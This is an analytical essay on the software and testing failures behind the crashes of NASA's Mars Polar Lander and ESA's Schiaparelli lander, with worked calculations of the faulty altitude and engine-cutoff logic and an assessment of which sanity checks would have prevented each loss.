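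The flight data also showed odd changes in the lander's spin about its long axis, which rose from 16 to 18 degrees a second during entry, fell to 12 before the parachute opened and then dropped almost to zero. The board thought thermal blankets had burned away unevenly and the parachute line had perhaps twisted. It found no connection between these changes and the sideways rotation that saturated the gyroscope.

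The inquiry's findings indicate that the gyroscope reached the end of its range and the IMU correctly flagged this. The error arose when, for a whole second, the software treated the limit as a measurement. ESA's first account had referred more broadly to "erroneous information" from the saturation, which could suggest a bad sensor.

### From a correct range to a negative altitude

The saturation flag cleared itself, unlike the touchdown flag on Mars Polar Lander. The gyroscope then returned to normal readings, and the software added them correctly to an attitude estimate that was already wrong by 165 degrees. The error remained because the software had no step for setting a new attitude during the descent.

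Schiaparelli's design merged radar measurements with a state estimate that depended on the gyroscopes, so any prolonged gyroscope saturation was extremely damaging. Martella (2017), of the prime contractor Thales Alenia Space Italia, describes this weakness in *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Mission Lesson Learnt Looking Forward to the ExoMars 2020*.

The error had no visible effect for more than a minute. The swinging died down within a few seconds, and the lander descended at a normal speed. The next step, releasing the heat shield, depended on a timer and so happened as planned. The estimated position and speed were already wrong too. Because the software computed that the lander was almost upside down, it would have counted the parachute's upward pull largely as a downward one. But none of the steps in that minute depended on altitude.

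This changed after the radar switched on at 14:46:19. The radar measured the slant range correctly, but the software converted it to an altitude with the wrong tilt. Around the time the engines fired, the range was roughly 3.8 km. If the whole attitude error counts as tilt, which fits the inquiry's description of a lander computed as nearly upside down, the calculation is:

altitude = 3.8 km × cos(165°) = 3.8 km × (−0.966) = −3.7 km

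The lander was hanging nearly upright, so its true altitude was close to 3.8 km and the computed altitude was about 7.5 km too low. As the lander fell, the slant range shortened and the negative altitude rose towards zero, so every 100 metres of real descent appeared in the calculation as a climb of about 97 metres.

The size of the error depended on how long the saturation flag stayed set. The next table uses the same slant range and ignores the lander's movement during the saturation.

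| Time the flag stays up | Error added to the attitude | Altitude computed from a 3.8 km range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 seconds | 2.8 degrees | 3.8 km |
| 0.25 seconds | 47 degrees | 2.6 km |
| 0.48 seconds | 90 degrees | 0 km |
| 0.88 seconds | 165 degrees | −3.7 km |

A flag lasting anywhere from 0.48 seconds to a full second would have made the altitude negative. A quarter-second flag would have left it positive, but the lander would probably still have crashed, because the software also used the attitude to steer with the engines, and an error of 47 degrees would have made it tilt the lander steeply.

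There is good evidence that the radar was working. Tolker-Nielsen reports that its ranges were consistent and showed no sign of a fault. Aboudan and colleagues reconstructed the descent from the radar data, the accelerations and a corrected rotation rate, and their reconstruction matched the measured ranges to within 150 metres. When ESA fed the erroneous information into a computer simulation of the control system, the simulation reproduced the negative altitude and the early end to the landing sequence.

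### The check that failed

Popular accounts of the crash often leave out the check that the software ran on the radar data. Spaceflight Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks on ExoMars descent* and ESA's announcement of the inquiry's results both go straight from the negative altitude to the release of the parachute, although ESA's announcement mentions "conflicting information" in the computer. A reader could easily conclude that the software never compared its sources.

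Before the software allowed radar measurements into the state estimate, it ran a consistency check that compared the radar's velocity and altitude with the IMU's. For the altitude, it converted the radar's slant range using the estimated attitude, as in the calculation above, and compared the result with the altitude derived from the IMU. The two sources disagreed, and the check failed for more than five seconds, correctly detecting that something was wrong.

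When the disagreement lasted, the software recorded a time-out at 14:46:46 and used the radar anyway. The engineers had programmed it to do this because the lander could not land without radar. They had also assumed that any disagreement would come from a radar fault, so they did not allow for a wrong attitude. In Tolker-Nielsen's words, the software "was instructed to mix inconsistent information".

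The popular account is right that the software also had no sanity check on the altitude, so it accepted a value several kilometres below the ground. It did not check whether the attitude was plausible either.

Rejecting the radar after the failed check would not have saved the lander. The software would then have had only the altitude from the IMU, whose accumulated errors can reach kilometres even in a normal descent. On this flight, the wrong attitude had also corrupted that altitude.

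The engineers therefore had good reason to use a doubtful radar when the alternative was a near-certain crash, and the radar was right. But the software calculated altitude from both the range and the attitude, and the engineers' rule allowed for a fault only in the range. Using the radar could help only if the software also stopped using the wrong attitude to interpret it.

The check alone could not have identified which source was wrong, because both sides of the comparison depended on the attitude estimate. The software used it to convert the radar range into an altitude and to determine the direction of the accelerations from which it calculated speed and position. A disagreement could therefore come from an error in the radar, the accelerometer or the attitude estimate, and the software needed further evidence to tell which.

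Some of that evidence was already on board. The radar pointed out of the lander's underside, so it could not have received echoes from the ground if the lander had been almost upside down. Tolker-Nielsen calls the estimated attitude "clearly impossible" for this reason. The four radar beams also indicated the tilt directly. Aboudan and colleagues' figure of 4.9 degrees comes from the ranges at 14:46:38, eight seconds before the time-out. The onboard software had the same kind of measurements but did not use them to check its attitude estimate.

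### Why the engines stopped after three seconds

Once the software had accepted the radar data, it entered the final phase of the descent. Its first task was to release the back shell and parachute when the altitude was low enough, and a negative altitude met that condition immediately. The lander separated at 14:46:49, and the first engine fired two seconds later.

The engines were supposed to run for about 30 seconds. According to ESA's *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli descent sequence* (2016), the lander would then hover briefly before dropping to the ground at a few metres a second. The lander used a combined figure, an estimate of its energy, to determine when to stop the engines.

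Two kinds of energy matter here. Potential energy depends on height, and kinetic energy depends on speed. Both are proportional to mass, so it is simpler to work with the energy of each kilogram:

energy per kilogram = gravity × altitude + ½ × (vertical speed)²

This sum is a sensible quantity to use for a landing. Ignoring air resistance, it equals half the square of the speed at which the lander would hit the ground if its engines stopped at that moment, so a low energy means a gentle drop. The rule can also allow for small variations, since a lander that is slightly too high can still stop its engines safely if it is moving slowly enough.

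The table applies the formula to three cases, with Martian gravity at 3.7 metres per second squared and energies in joules per kilogram. The speed of 80 metres a second is an illustrative assumption, close to the 79 metres a second that Aboudan and colleagues estimated for Schiaparelli under its parachute.

| | Planned engine stop | Schiaparelli's true state | State with the computed altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
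| Altitude | 2 m | 3,700 m | −3,700 m |
| Vertical speed | 0 m/s | 80 m/s | 80 m/s |
| Potential energy | 7.4 | 13,690 | −13,690 |
| Kinetic energy | 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Total | 7.4 | 16,890 | −10,490 |

The inquiry does not give the actual threshold, but stopping the engines at a hover 2 metres up would require one of about 7.4 joules per kilogram. The true energy was more than 2,000 times as high, so the engines would have kept firing if the software had used the correct altitude. The wrong altitude made the calculated total far below zero, which already met the condition for stopping them.

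The exact speed hardly matters to the sign of the total energy. Kinetic energy is always positive, because the speed is squared, but it would have had to exceed 13,690 joules per kilogram to bring the total above zero. That requires a vertical speed of about 165 metres a second, more than twice the lander's speed under the parachute and faster than its estimated speed at impact.

The engines fired for three seconds because a separate rule in the software that controlled their pulses set that as the minimum firing time. The main software commanded them to stop as soon as the rule allowed, and would have stopped them even sooner without it. The engines seem to have worked correctly while they ran.

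The lander then fell for about 34 seconds. The inquiry estimated that it hit the ground at about 150 metres a second (540 kilometres an hour), nearly seven times the impact speed calculated for Mars Polar Lander. Without air, a fall from 3,700 metres with a starting speed of 80 metres a second would end at about 184 metres a second, so the estimate is lower, as expected with atmospheric drag.

During the fall, the software switched to its surface mode and started the scientific instruments. The instrument package sent one packet of data about its own condition before the signal ended. The next day, NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter photographed a new dark mark of about 15 by 40 metres near the planned landing site, with the parachute about a kilometre to the south.

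## Why testing and review missed both faults

Both landers launched with the faults in their software despite several rounds of testing and review. Mars Polar Lander's engineers had seen the false touchdown signals in a leg test 18 months before launch. Schiaparelli's engineers had run simulations in which the lander turned at more than 80% of the gyroscope's limit. In each project, information that could have exposed the fault did not reach the people who wrote and tested the software.

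### The sentence missing from the software specification

Engineers on a large project write requirements in layers. A system-level document states what the spacecraft must do, and each team derives a more detailed specification from it for its own part. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built Mars Polar Lander under JPL's management. In September 1996, a change to the system requirements specified how to handle the touchdown sensors. The table compares those requirements with the specification the programmers worked from, as JPL reproduces them.

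| System requirements | Software specification |
|---|---|
| Read each sensor 100 times a second | The same |
| Start reading before entry, to keep the processor's workload constant | Read the sensors during entry, descent and landing, whether or not a touchdown can yet stop the engines |
| Do not use the readings until 12 metres above the surface (later 40) | Nothing |
| Test each sensor before use, and ignore any that has failed | When a touchdown can first stop the engines, mark as bad any sensor that shows touchdown twice in a row |
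| Count two consecutive readings from one sensor as a touchdown | The same, for any sensor not marked as bad |

Only the altitude requirement disappeared. JPL thinks its absence may explain why the programmers let the touchdown flag become true high above the ground and saw no need to clear it at 40 metres. No unit test covered the requirement either, because a unit test exercises one piece of software by itself and checks it against the requirements written for that piece. The engineers who planned the tests of the whole spacecraft did not have it on their list.

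Restoring the sentence might not have been enough. The software did wait until an altitude of 40 metres before it could stop the engines, and a programmer could reasonably have thought that this satisfied the rule. The wording left unclear whether storing a touchdown at 1,500 metres counted as "using" the readings. The sentence was meant to protect the lander from failed sensors and brief false signals, but it mentioned neither, so a reader could not have worked out the answer from its purpose. JPL similarly concluded that a test of the missing sentence could have caught the fault, while a test of an explicit requirement to withstand the legs' false signals would have caught it.

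Mars Polar Lander had no software requirement at any level to clear spurious sensor signals before using the readings. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) makes this its main criticism of the software and points out that sensors attached to moving mechanisms often produce such signals.

The omission became dangerous because the rule about the processor's workload meant the software was already reading the sensors when the legs unfolded. JPL says that, in hindsight, it would have been better not to read them above 40 metres. But the engineers could have kept the rule safely if the programmers had known how the sensors would behave during the descent.

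### The leg test and the code walkthrough

On 16 June 1997, engineers unfolded the legs in a test and recorded brief touchdown signals from the sensors. Nobody recognised the signals' importance. On 30 June, Lockheed Martin's engineers met to review the touchdown software but did not discuss them.

The meeting was a walkthrough, in which engineers go through a piece of software together and look for mistakes. Lockheed Martin required separate walkthroughs for each piece's requirements, design, code and test plan. JPL found that the walkthroughs were well attended and that the engineers properly recorded and closed the resulting actions. However, the engineer responsible for the leg sensors did not attend the walkthroughs of the touchdown software. He would probably have known about the false signals and could have told the programmers. Without him, the others had no particular reason to ask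 what would happen if a leg sensor signalled touchdown while the lander was still on its parachute.

JPL could only guess why the test result had not reached the programmers in some other way. The mechanical engineers may have failed to report it in time. The systems engineer may have heard about it and assumed that the 40-metre rule dealt with it, not knowing that the rule was missing from the software specification. The programmers may never have told the mechanical engineers how the software recognised a touchdown, in which case the engineers would not have known that a pulse of a few milliseconds mattered.

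Reading the code was also a poor way to find this fault, because a line was missing and all the existing lines were correct. JPL recommended that reviewers work from diagrams of the logic, which make it easier to follow a value from one step to the next.

The same process missed another serious mistake. After landing, the software was supposed to switch to a backup receiver if 24 hours passed without a command from Earth. But the timer restarted whenever the lander woke from sleep, and the lander was never awake for 24 hours at a time. The countdown also depended on a command arriving through the main receiver, which might have broken during the descent. Engineers had tested the switch, but they set up each test by sending commands to the lander after its simulated landing, which would be impossible with a broken receiver. Investigators found the mistake only after the loss, while trying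 to explain the lander's silence. It probably did not cause the loss, since JPL thought it unlikely that the receiver had failed during the descent. But the walkthroughs and tests missed two faults in the logic of critical software, so one engineer's absence from one set of meetings can't be the whole explanation.

### Tests that came close

Engineers had a good chance of finding the touchdown fault on 4 June 1998, seven months before launch, when they unfolded the legs on the lander itself with the touchdown software running. The sensors probably produced their usual false signals, but the software registered nothing. It also registered nothing when technicians pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing. The cause was a mistake in a wiring drawing, which had led the technicians to connect the sensors wrongly.

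The technicians rewired the sensors and pushed up on the footpads again, and this time the software detected a touchdown. They did not unfold the legs again. The push was a reasonable test of the new wiring, but it produced a lasting signal, like that of a foot on the ground, rather than the brief signal produced when the legs unfold.

JPL says that repeating the full test might have revealed the fault, and it is right to be cautious. With correct wiring, the legs would probably have set the flag, but nothing visible would have happened at that moment. The engineers would have noticed the fault only if they had gone on to simulate the descent to 40 metres or had checked the flag after the legs stopped moving.

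The successful test with a sensor stuck on gave the engineers false confidence. They had tried a signal that started at touchdown and one that was always on, but not one that started and ended in the air. In testing, the software received such a signal only after the loss, through the mistaken button press on the 2001 lander.

JPL's review board later graded the lander's test programme by function. For the touchdown phase, it rated the leg tests, drop tests and stability analysis as adequate, but the tests of touchdown sensing as inadequate. The board also found that engineers had not fully tested the flight software with fault injection, which means deliberately feeding a program bad inputs to see how it responds.

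### The fault tree before the landing

Ten weeks before Mars Polar Lander was due to land, NASA lost its companion spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter. With the lander already on its way, JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts to look for anything that could go wrong on arrival. They drew up a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a failure and works back through all the events that could lead to it. Before launch, the project had drawn fault trees for some individual mechanisms but not for the spacecraft as a whole. It had also analysed the effects of failures in individual parts, but JPL notes that engineers doing this kind of analysis can focus on the details and overlook the whole system.

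The fault tree included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors, the event that probably destroyed the lander. For each possible failure, the experts reviewed design documents and test records and interviewed engineers. Lockheed Martin explained how the touchdown software worked and how its engineers had tested it, and according to JPL the experts had no concerns after this. The experts issued their final report on 1 December 1999, two days before the landing.

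The experts had therefore identified the right danger and asked the right people about it. But Lockheed Martin's engineers did not yet know about the fault. They presumably described what the software was meant to do, and they could truthfully add that it had passed the test with the stuck sensor. The accidental button press later exposed the fault in a single run because it showed what the software actually did.

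### Schiaparelli's simulated parachute

Schiaparelli's engineers could not rehearse a Mars landing on Earth, so they relied on a computer simulation of the whole descent. Tolker-Nielsen describes it as the only tool that could verify the landing's performance before the flight. It combined separate models of the atmosphere, the parachute, the radar, the engines and other parts. The engineers used the *Monte Carlo* method, which meant simulating the descent many times with slightly different random conditions each time, and they used the spread of results to decide how much margin the design needed. NASA uses the same method, but one seriously wrong model can make all the results worthless.

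The parachute model left out the repeated widening and narrowing of the canopy, which the inquiry board later found sufficient to explain the fast rotation. It also left out the canopy's sideways movement. The model assumed that the parachute's position as it began to fill depended on which way the lander was pointing when the mortar fired, but in NASA's experience the two are unrelated.

The engineers expected the parachute to open at between 1.88 and 2.07 times the speed of sound, and it opened at about 2.05. But they didn't anticipate how a parachute behaves at that speed. According to Tolker-Nielsen, the uneven forces on a canopy grow exponentially above about 1.4 times the speed of sound and become severe at about twice the speed of sound. He cites a paper on parachute models that NASA's engineers and their colleagues published in 2013, three years before Schiaparelli's launch.

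The project had cancelled a planned high-altitude drop test of the parachute. The board concluded that the test would not have revealed the problem, because the parachute would have opened below the speed of sound.

Even the flawed simulation showed the lander turning at more than 150 degrees a second in some runs. The gyroscope's limit was about 187.5, which left a margin of only 25%. Tolker-Nielsen calls this margin "clearly not adequate". The engineers considered it sufficient, so they did not treat saturation as a danger or analyse how it would affect the landing.

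The board thought the engineers should have followed up those runs with a *worst-case analysis*, which deliberately sets the most important conditions to their most unfavourable values. A Monte Carlo simulation is unlikely to find such combinations. If three conditions vary independently and each has a 1% chance of being extreme, all three will be extreme in only about one run in a million, so even 10,000 runs have about a 1% chance of including one such case. A combination that rare may not matter if the percentages are right, but the engineers had little basis for being sure of them for a parachute at twice the speed of sound.

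The engineers could, for example, have varied the angle between the lander's axis and the riser, the line to the parachute. The board thought this angle probably exceeded 8 or 9 degrees in flight, enough to turn the lander faster than the gyroscope could measure. Trying larger angles might therefore have revealed the danger without a better model of the canopy. But the engineers would have had to try angles well beyond those in their simulations, since the flight data showed much larger angles than predicted.

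### The flag that nobody timed

The engineers expected the saturation flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it stayed up for about a second. Software inside the IMU set the flag's duration. The prime contractor had not given the supplier a clear specification for that duration, and Tolker-Nielsen reports that nobody measured it when the project accepted the unit. After delivery, nobody tested how the IMU behaved in saturation either.

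The project had a test bench that connected the onboard computer to working models of the lander's equipment, including an IMU, but the bench could not stimulate the IMU as real motion would. Engineers checked only the IMU's electrical connections and whether its signals had the right sign, and they could not include it in tests of the navigation software. For simulations, they relied on a mathematical model of the IMU that the prime contractor had written. Tolker-Nielsen thought the IMU's supplier was better placed to write such a complicated model and should in any case have formally validated it.

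The simulation could have reproduced the crash only if both the parachute model and the IMU model had been right, so each mistake probably helped to hide the other. If the engineers had simulated the parachute correctly but kept the expected flag duration of 15 milliseconds, the gyroscope would have saturated in some runs. Each flag would then have added at most 2.8 degrees of rotation, and most of the simulated landings would probably have succeeded. If they had used the true flag duration but kept the old parachute model, the gyroscope would never have saturated and the flag would never have been set.

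Measuring the flag directly would have avoided this difficulty, because an engineer can rotate the IMU faster than its limit and time how long the flag stays set without knowing anything about parachutes. The investigators' tests after the crash showed that such rotation was practical to produce. The engineers had little reason to think of this test beforehand, since they did not expect the IMU to saturate in flight.

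Tolker-Nielsen's inquiry concluded that Schiaparelli would probably have landed successfully if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds. The small attitude error calculated above supports this. But nobody knows whether the lander would have braked to a height of 2 metres and survived the drop, because it never got that far.

The board added that if Schiaparelli had landed successfully, probably nobody would have discovered its other weaknesses. These included the parachute model and the assumption that only the radar could be wrong. The next ExoMars lander, which ESA and Russia then planned for 2020, was to use a guidance design and a parachute model based on Schiaparelli's. It could therefore have had the same weaknesses if the flag had lasted for less time and Schiaparelli had survived.

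The mistake in the sign of the rotation made no difference to the crash, but it shows how a gap in a specification can pass from one team to the next. The error was in the model of the navigation algorithm given to a subcontractor, who carried it over into the flight software. ESA's software specialists concluded that the software had performed as expected, meaning that the subcontractor had built what it was given. A test comparing a known rotation with the computed one during saturation should have revealed the wrong sign. Nobody seems to have run one, since the mistake survived until the flight.

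### Who had the missing information

In both projects, the programmers followed their specification, but it left out how a piece of hardware behaved, so more tests against the same specification would also have passed.

The Mars Polar Lander project already had the information it needed to find the fault. The mechanical engineers had recorded the false signals, the systems engineers had written the 40-metre rule, and the programmers knew how the flag worked. Any of these groups could have found the fault with a few facts from the others. JPL's recommendations are mostly about getting such facts to the right people. For example, hardware engineers must attend the walkthroughs of software that uses their equipment, and those who run a test must share the results with the rest of the project. Engineers must also document every hardware signal that the software uses in a decision, including how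 it behaves, and repeat a flawed test after correcting the setup.

Better communication within Schiaparelli's project would have achieved less. The people running the simulations knew about the high rotation rates, and passing that on might have started a useful discussion. But nobody on the project had measured how long the flag lasted, so there was no correct figure to pass on. The supplier may have known it, since it was set in the IMU's software, although the inquiry does not say so. The specialists who knew how supersonic parachutes behave were mainly at another agency. Tolker-Nielsen therefore recommends detailed specifications in suppliers' contracts, tests of the most important requirements, and a project member to control the acceptance of equipment. He also advises ESA to ask NASA's engineers to check the parachute model for the next mission.

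Some engineers on Mars Polar Lander knew that the false signals would occur and may have thought that the software ignored them. Testing the software with those signals would have been enough to check that belief. The Schiaparelli engineers did not expect the saturation at all, and to correct that expectation, somebody had to doubt a simulation that appeared to show a comfortable margin.

### Money and schedule

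Both inquiries also examined the engineers' working conditions. These conditions may explain why people made mistakes or failed to notice them, but they are not part of the technical explanation of either crash.

NASA ran Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander as a single project, Mars '98. NASA's assessment team compared its cost with that of Mars Pathfinder, which had landed successfully in 1997. In 1999 dollars, Pathfinder cost about $200 million to develop. Mars '98 cost about $190 million for two spacecraft with about three times as much science. The team concluded that Mars '98 was underfunded by at least 30%. The project therefore needed at least $247 million if the 30% refers to its actual budget, or at least $271 million if it refers to the necessary budget.

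The team gave several reasons for the shortfall, including an aggressive proposal from Lockheed Martin. It also described a misunderstanding between NASA headquarters and JPL. Headquarters set objectives and limits, which JPL's managers took as orders that left no room for a higher budget. The managers wanted to impress their customer and did not push their concerns about risk, so headquarters believed they agreed with the plan.

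JPL's board found that many of Lockheed Martin's developers worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few worked 80. Many important technical areas had only one person, with no colleague to check the work. JPL itself had about ten technical and management people on the project, far fewer than usual. Reviewers often raised the right concerns, but the project usually closed them based on Lockheed Martin's answers, without getting an independent technical opinion.

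Weight was another constraint. NASA had chosen a rocket that could send 565 kilograms to Mars, compared with 950 for Pathfinder's rocket. At an early design review, Mars Polar Lander had a weight margin of 15%, but JPL's board thought at least 25% would have been prudent. Engineers and managers then spent much of their time making the lander lighter, time they could have spent reducing risks.

The board believed that these conditions led to a breakdown in communication between groups. That fits the history of the leg test, whose results did not reach the programmers. But the board was judging the project as a whole, and JPL does not say in its account of the touchdown fault that anyone left out the repeat of the leg test to save time or money. The assessment team's comparison of six missions gives some further support. The three failures all lacked adequate margins of money, time or weight,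 while two of the three successes had them. The third success, Deep Space 1, did not, but NASA could delay its launch and lower its requirements. Six missions are a small sample, and the team knew the outcomes when it judged the margins.

Launch dates add to the pressure, because a good opportunity to launch to Mars comes only about every 26 months. NASA's team advised managers to miss one if a spacecraft was not ready. Tolker-Nielsen found similar pressure on Schiaparelli, where money was constantly short. During development, the project gave up its redundant avionics (a second set of critical electronics). In his view, this change and the rush to launch in 2016 allowed shortcuts in the work on detecting and handling failures.

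The lack of backup electronics probably did not cause the crash directly. A second IMU of the same type would have gone through the same rotation, reached the same limit and raised the same flag for just as long. Spare hardware protects against a broken unit, but Schiaparelli's IMU was working. Tolker-Nielsen also rejects the idea that a lander without backups must have simple software.

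## Which checks would have saved the two landers

One extra line of software would probably have saved Mars Polar Lander. Schiaparelli needed more, because a check that rejected its negative altitude would have left the software with no altitude to use for landing. Neither inquiry tested its recommended checks one at a time against the descent, so most of the conclusions in the tables below are inferred from the published timings.

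### Mars Polar Lander and the 50-millisecond limit

A check on the touchdown signal can let a false signal through, or it can delay or reject a real one, leaving the engines firing after a foot has touched the ground. The software had to end thrust within 50 milliseconds of contact and already used 10 to 20 milliseconds to confirm the signal. Each "yes" in the table assumes the lander was otherwise healthy at 40 metres.

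| Check | What it would have found | What the lander would have had to do next | Would it have saved the lander? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the flag on every pass | A touchdown signal at 1,500 m that soon ended | Continue as planned | Yes | Review board |
| Clear the flag once, at 40 m | An old flag | Continue as planned | Yes | Inference |
| Ignore the sensors above 40 m | Nothing, since the pulses had ended | Start using the readings | Yes | Review board |
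| Compare touchdown with altitude and speed | A "touchdown" at 40 m and 13 m/s | Clear the flag and keep braking | Yes, but only if it cleared the flag | Inference |
| Require four readings in a row | No pulse, unless one lasted more than 30 ms | Continue as planned | Probably | Inference |
| Require touchdown signals from two legs | One, two or three old flags | Wait for a second leg | Uncertain | Inference |
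| Reject any leg whose flag is set at 40 m | One, two or three old flags | Rely on the remaining legs | Probably | Inference |

The 2001 lander's software clears the flag on every pass, and JPL concluded that this would keep the engines running until a real touchdown. A writer for Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, traced the original logic with pencil and paper and confirmed that nothing in it cleared the flag.

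Clearing the flag once, at 40 metres, would have worked equally well. Below that height, the software stops the engines on the same pass that sets the flag, so the flag has no time to become out of date. The single reset works only if the software clears the flag before it enables the shutdown. Neither version delays the response to a real touchdown.

JPL preferred not to read the sensors above 40 metres, but this conflicts with the rule that the processor's workload should stay constant. A programmer could get the same protection by reading the sensors throughout the descent and discarding the results until 40 metres. At that height, the software would need two fresh readings to test whether a sensor had stuck on. This would take at most 20 milliseconds, during which the lander would descend about 26 centimetres.

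Comparing the touchdown signal with the altitude is probably the most obvious check, though it is harder than it looks. According to JPL, the software enabled the touchdown check as soon as the radar was switched off, so the comparison would have had to use the last radar altitude. That reading was still almost exact on the next pass, since the lander descends only 13 centimetres in 10 milliseconds, and comparing the two then would easily have exposed the false touchdown.

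Later in the descent, the software would have had to estimate its height from the accelerometers. If its estimate of vertical speed was off by half a metre a second, its height estimate would be off by 4 metres after eight seconds, a plausible time for descending the last 40 metres. A rule that rejected every touchdown signal above an estimated 2 metres could reject a real one and leave the engines firing on the ground. The limit would have to be higher, perhaps 10 metres.

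The software would also have to clear the flag after rejecting it. Otherwise the flag would stay TRUE, and the engines would stop as soon as the estimated height fell below the limit. A lander that lost thrust at 10 metres while descending at 2.4 metres a second would hit the ground at about 9 metres a second, nearly four times the planned speed. A speed check would have the same problem, because the old flag would stop the engines once the lander slowed enough to pass the check. JPL says more robust logic would have improved the chance of surviving a premature signal, but it does not say what that logic should have compared.

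### Why a longer signal was a poor substitute

The software could have required more than two readings in a row, but each extra reading uses another 10 milliseconds of the 50 available. The earlier formula for the chance that a pulse sets the flag extends to any number of readings *n*. For a pulse of *d* milliseconds:

chance of setting the flag = (*d* − 10(*n* − 1)) / 10, for *d* between 10(*n* − 1) and 10*n*

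Shorter pulses never set the flag and longer ones always do. The table shows the results for 26.5 milliseconds, the longest pulse in the vacuum-chamber tests, and 33 milliseconds, the highest mean in the whole test programme.

| Readings required | Time to confirm a real touchdown | Chance that a 26.5 ms pulse sets the flag | Chance that a 33 ms pulse sets the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (as flown) | 10–20 ms | 100% | 100% |
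| 3 | 20–30 ms | 65% | 100% |
| 4 | 30–40 ms | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 40–50 ms | 0% | 0% |

Four readings would have rejected all six pulses from the vacuum chamber, but would have left only 10 to 20 milliseconds for the software to send the command and for the engine valves to close. Five readings could have used up all the time allowed. Even five readings might not have rejected every false pulse, because 33 milliseconds is a mean and individual pulses may have lasted longer. Sampling more often would not have helped, because the software would still have had to wait longer than the longest false pulse.

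Unlike clearing the flag, requiring a longer signal gives some protection against a jolt below 40 metres. An engineer worried about such jolts could clear the flag on every pass and also require three readings, which would add a delay of 10 milliseconds.

Requiring touchdown signals from two legs might not have saved Mars Polar Lander, because the flags stayed set and the legs did not have to signal at the same moment. The chance that at least two legs set their flags is 20% with the pulses from the first vacuum-chamber test and 68% with those from the second. The rule would also have kept the engines firing after the first foot touched a slope, which is why the designers had let a signal from any one leg stop them.

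The existing health test, which examined only the latest readings, could also have rejected any leg whose flag was already set at 40 metres. This would have caught the false signals, but the lander would have ignored sensors that were working again. If each leg has a 50% chance of setting its flag, as the vacuum-chamber tests suggest, all three do so in about one landing in eight. The lander would then reach the ground with no touchdown sensor left, and its engines would keep firing. Clearing the flag instead would remove the false signal and let the lander keep using the sensor.

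### Five checks for Schiaparelli, and a sixth

In Recommendation 05, Tolker-Nielsen recommends robust sanity checks in the landing software, with five examples: checks on the attitude, the sign of the altitude, the vertical acceleration, sudden changes in altitude, and agreement with the timeline calculated before the flight. A sixth check could compare the estimated attitude with the radar data, since the radar was receiving echoes from the ground while the estimate had it pointing at the sky.

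The inquiry board believed that a landing "could potentially have been achieved" after the saturation, using equipment already on board. It did not say which check would have been enough. The times and the verdict on each check below are inferences, which assume that the software ran each check on every new value. Schiaparelli separated from its parachute at 14:46:49.

| Check | What it would have found | Earliest time (UTC) | What the lander would have had to do next | Would it have saved the lander? |
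|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | A lander almost upside down under its parachute | About 14:45:25 | Find a new attitude | Possibly, with more than 80 seconds to do so |
| Radar echoes against attitude | Ground echoes from a radar supposedly facing the sky | 14:46:28 or earlier | Discard the attitude and calculate the tilt from the radar | Possibly |
| Sign of the altitude | An altitude kilometres below ground | 14:46:28 or earlier | Work out whether the range or the attitude is wrong | Not by itself |
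| Vertical acceleration | A downward acceleration of about twice gravity | 14:46:46, or earlier if run under the parachute | Discard the attitude and find a new one | Possibly |
| Jump in altitude | A change of several kilometres within a second | 14:46:46 | Work out which altitude is wrong | Not by itself |
| Planned timeline | A separation about 35 seconds early | 14:46:49 | Stay on the parachute | Not by itself |

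On Schiaparelli, an attitude check would have given the most warning. While the gyroscope was saturated, the IMU set a flag marking its readings as unreliable. A simple timer could have detected that the flag stayed set far longer than the expected 15 milliseconds and recorded the attitude as suspect. That record would have been useful 80 seconds later, when the radar and IMU disagreed and the software had to choose between them. The record needed to persist after the flag cleared itself, even though Mars Polar Lander's software had the opposite fault of keeping a flag it should have cleared.

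The accelerometers could also have exposed the error before the radar was on. Once the swinging died down, the lander descended at a nearly steady speed, so the parachute's upward pull roughly balanced the lander's weight. The accelerometers measured this pull toward the lander's top, so the top had to be facing up, but the estimated attitude had it facing down. This method can't measure the tilt precisely, because the pull runs along the parachute line even when the lander swings, but it can distinguish upright from upside down. Tolker-Nielsen lists accelerations among the measurements the software could have cross-checked, but doesn't give this calculation.

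The check on vertical acceleration relies on the same pull. Nothing falls faster than gravity alone would make it fall unless something pushes it down. With an attitude error of 165 degrees, the software would have turned the parachute's upward pull of about 3.7 metres per second squared into a downward one:

computed downward acceleration = 3.7 − 3.7 × cos(165°) = 7.3 metres per second squared

That is almost twice Martian gravity. The board proposed this check for the terminal descent and landing, which on Schiaparelli began at 14:46:46, three seconds before the parachute separated. Under the parachute, the same test could have detected the error more than a minute earlier. It would have had to start after the swinging stopped, because a brief jolt from a violent parachute opening could exceed the limit even when the attitude estimate was correct.

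A check on the sign of the altitude is the simplest of the six and would have caught the fault as soon as the software converted a radar range to an altitude. It would almost never raise a false alarm kilometres above the ground, but it would need some tolerance near touchdown, where an error of a metre or two could make a correct landing look like a descent below the surface. It would also miss any error that left the altitude positive. If the saturation flag had lasted a quarter of a second, for example, the computed altitude would have been a plausible 2.6 km instead of the true 3.8 km.

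Checking for a sudden jump is more difficult. The board's example is an altitude that goes from 3.7 km to a negative value in one second, which is impossible for a lander descending at about 80 metres a second. But the software's altitude can also jump when the radar corrects an accumulated error. In Aboudan and colleagues' reconstruction, the typical error was kilometres before the radar data entered the calculation and tens of metres afterward. A strict limit on changes to the state estimate would therefore have rejected the very correction the radar was there to provide. (The Japanese lunar lander Hakuto-R crashed in 2023 after its software rejected a correct altitude because of a sudden change.)

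Comparing consecutive radar altitudes would avoid that false alarm, but it would have missed Schiaparelli's fault. The attitude estimate was already wrong when the radar came on, so the radar altitudes were negative from the start and then changed smoothly. The jump appears only when the software compares the first radar altitude with an earlier value. Later radar altitudes are consistent with the first, so the software has to record that this one check failed.

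Checking the timeline would have been a rougher test. Schiaparelli separated from its parachute at about 3.9 km instead of the planned 1.2 km. At about 78 metres a second, it would have taken another 35 seconds to reach the planned height. A rule against separating more than, say, 20 seconds early would have kept it on the parachute. The limit could not be much tighter, because the atmosphere and winds affect how long a descent takes.

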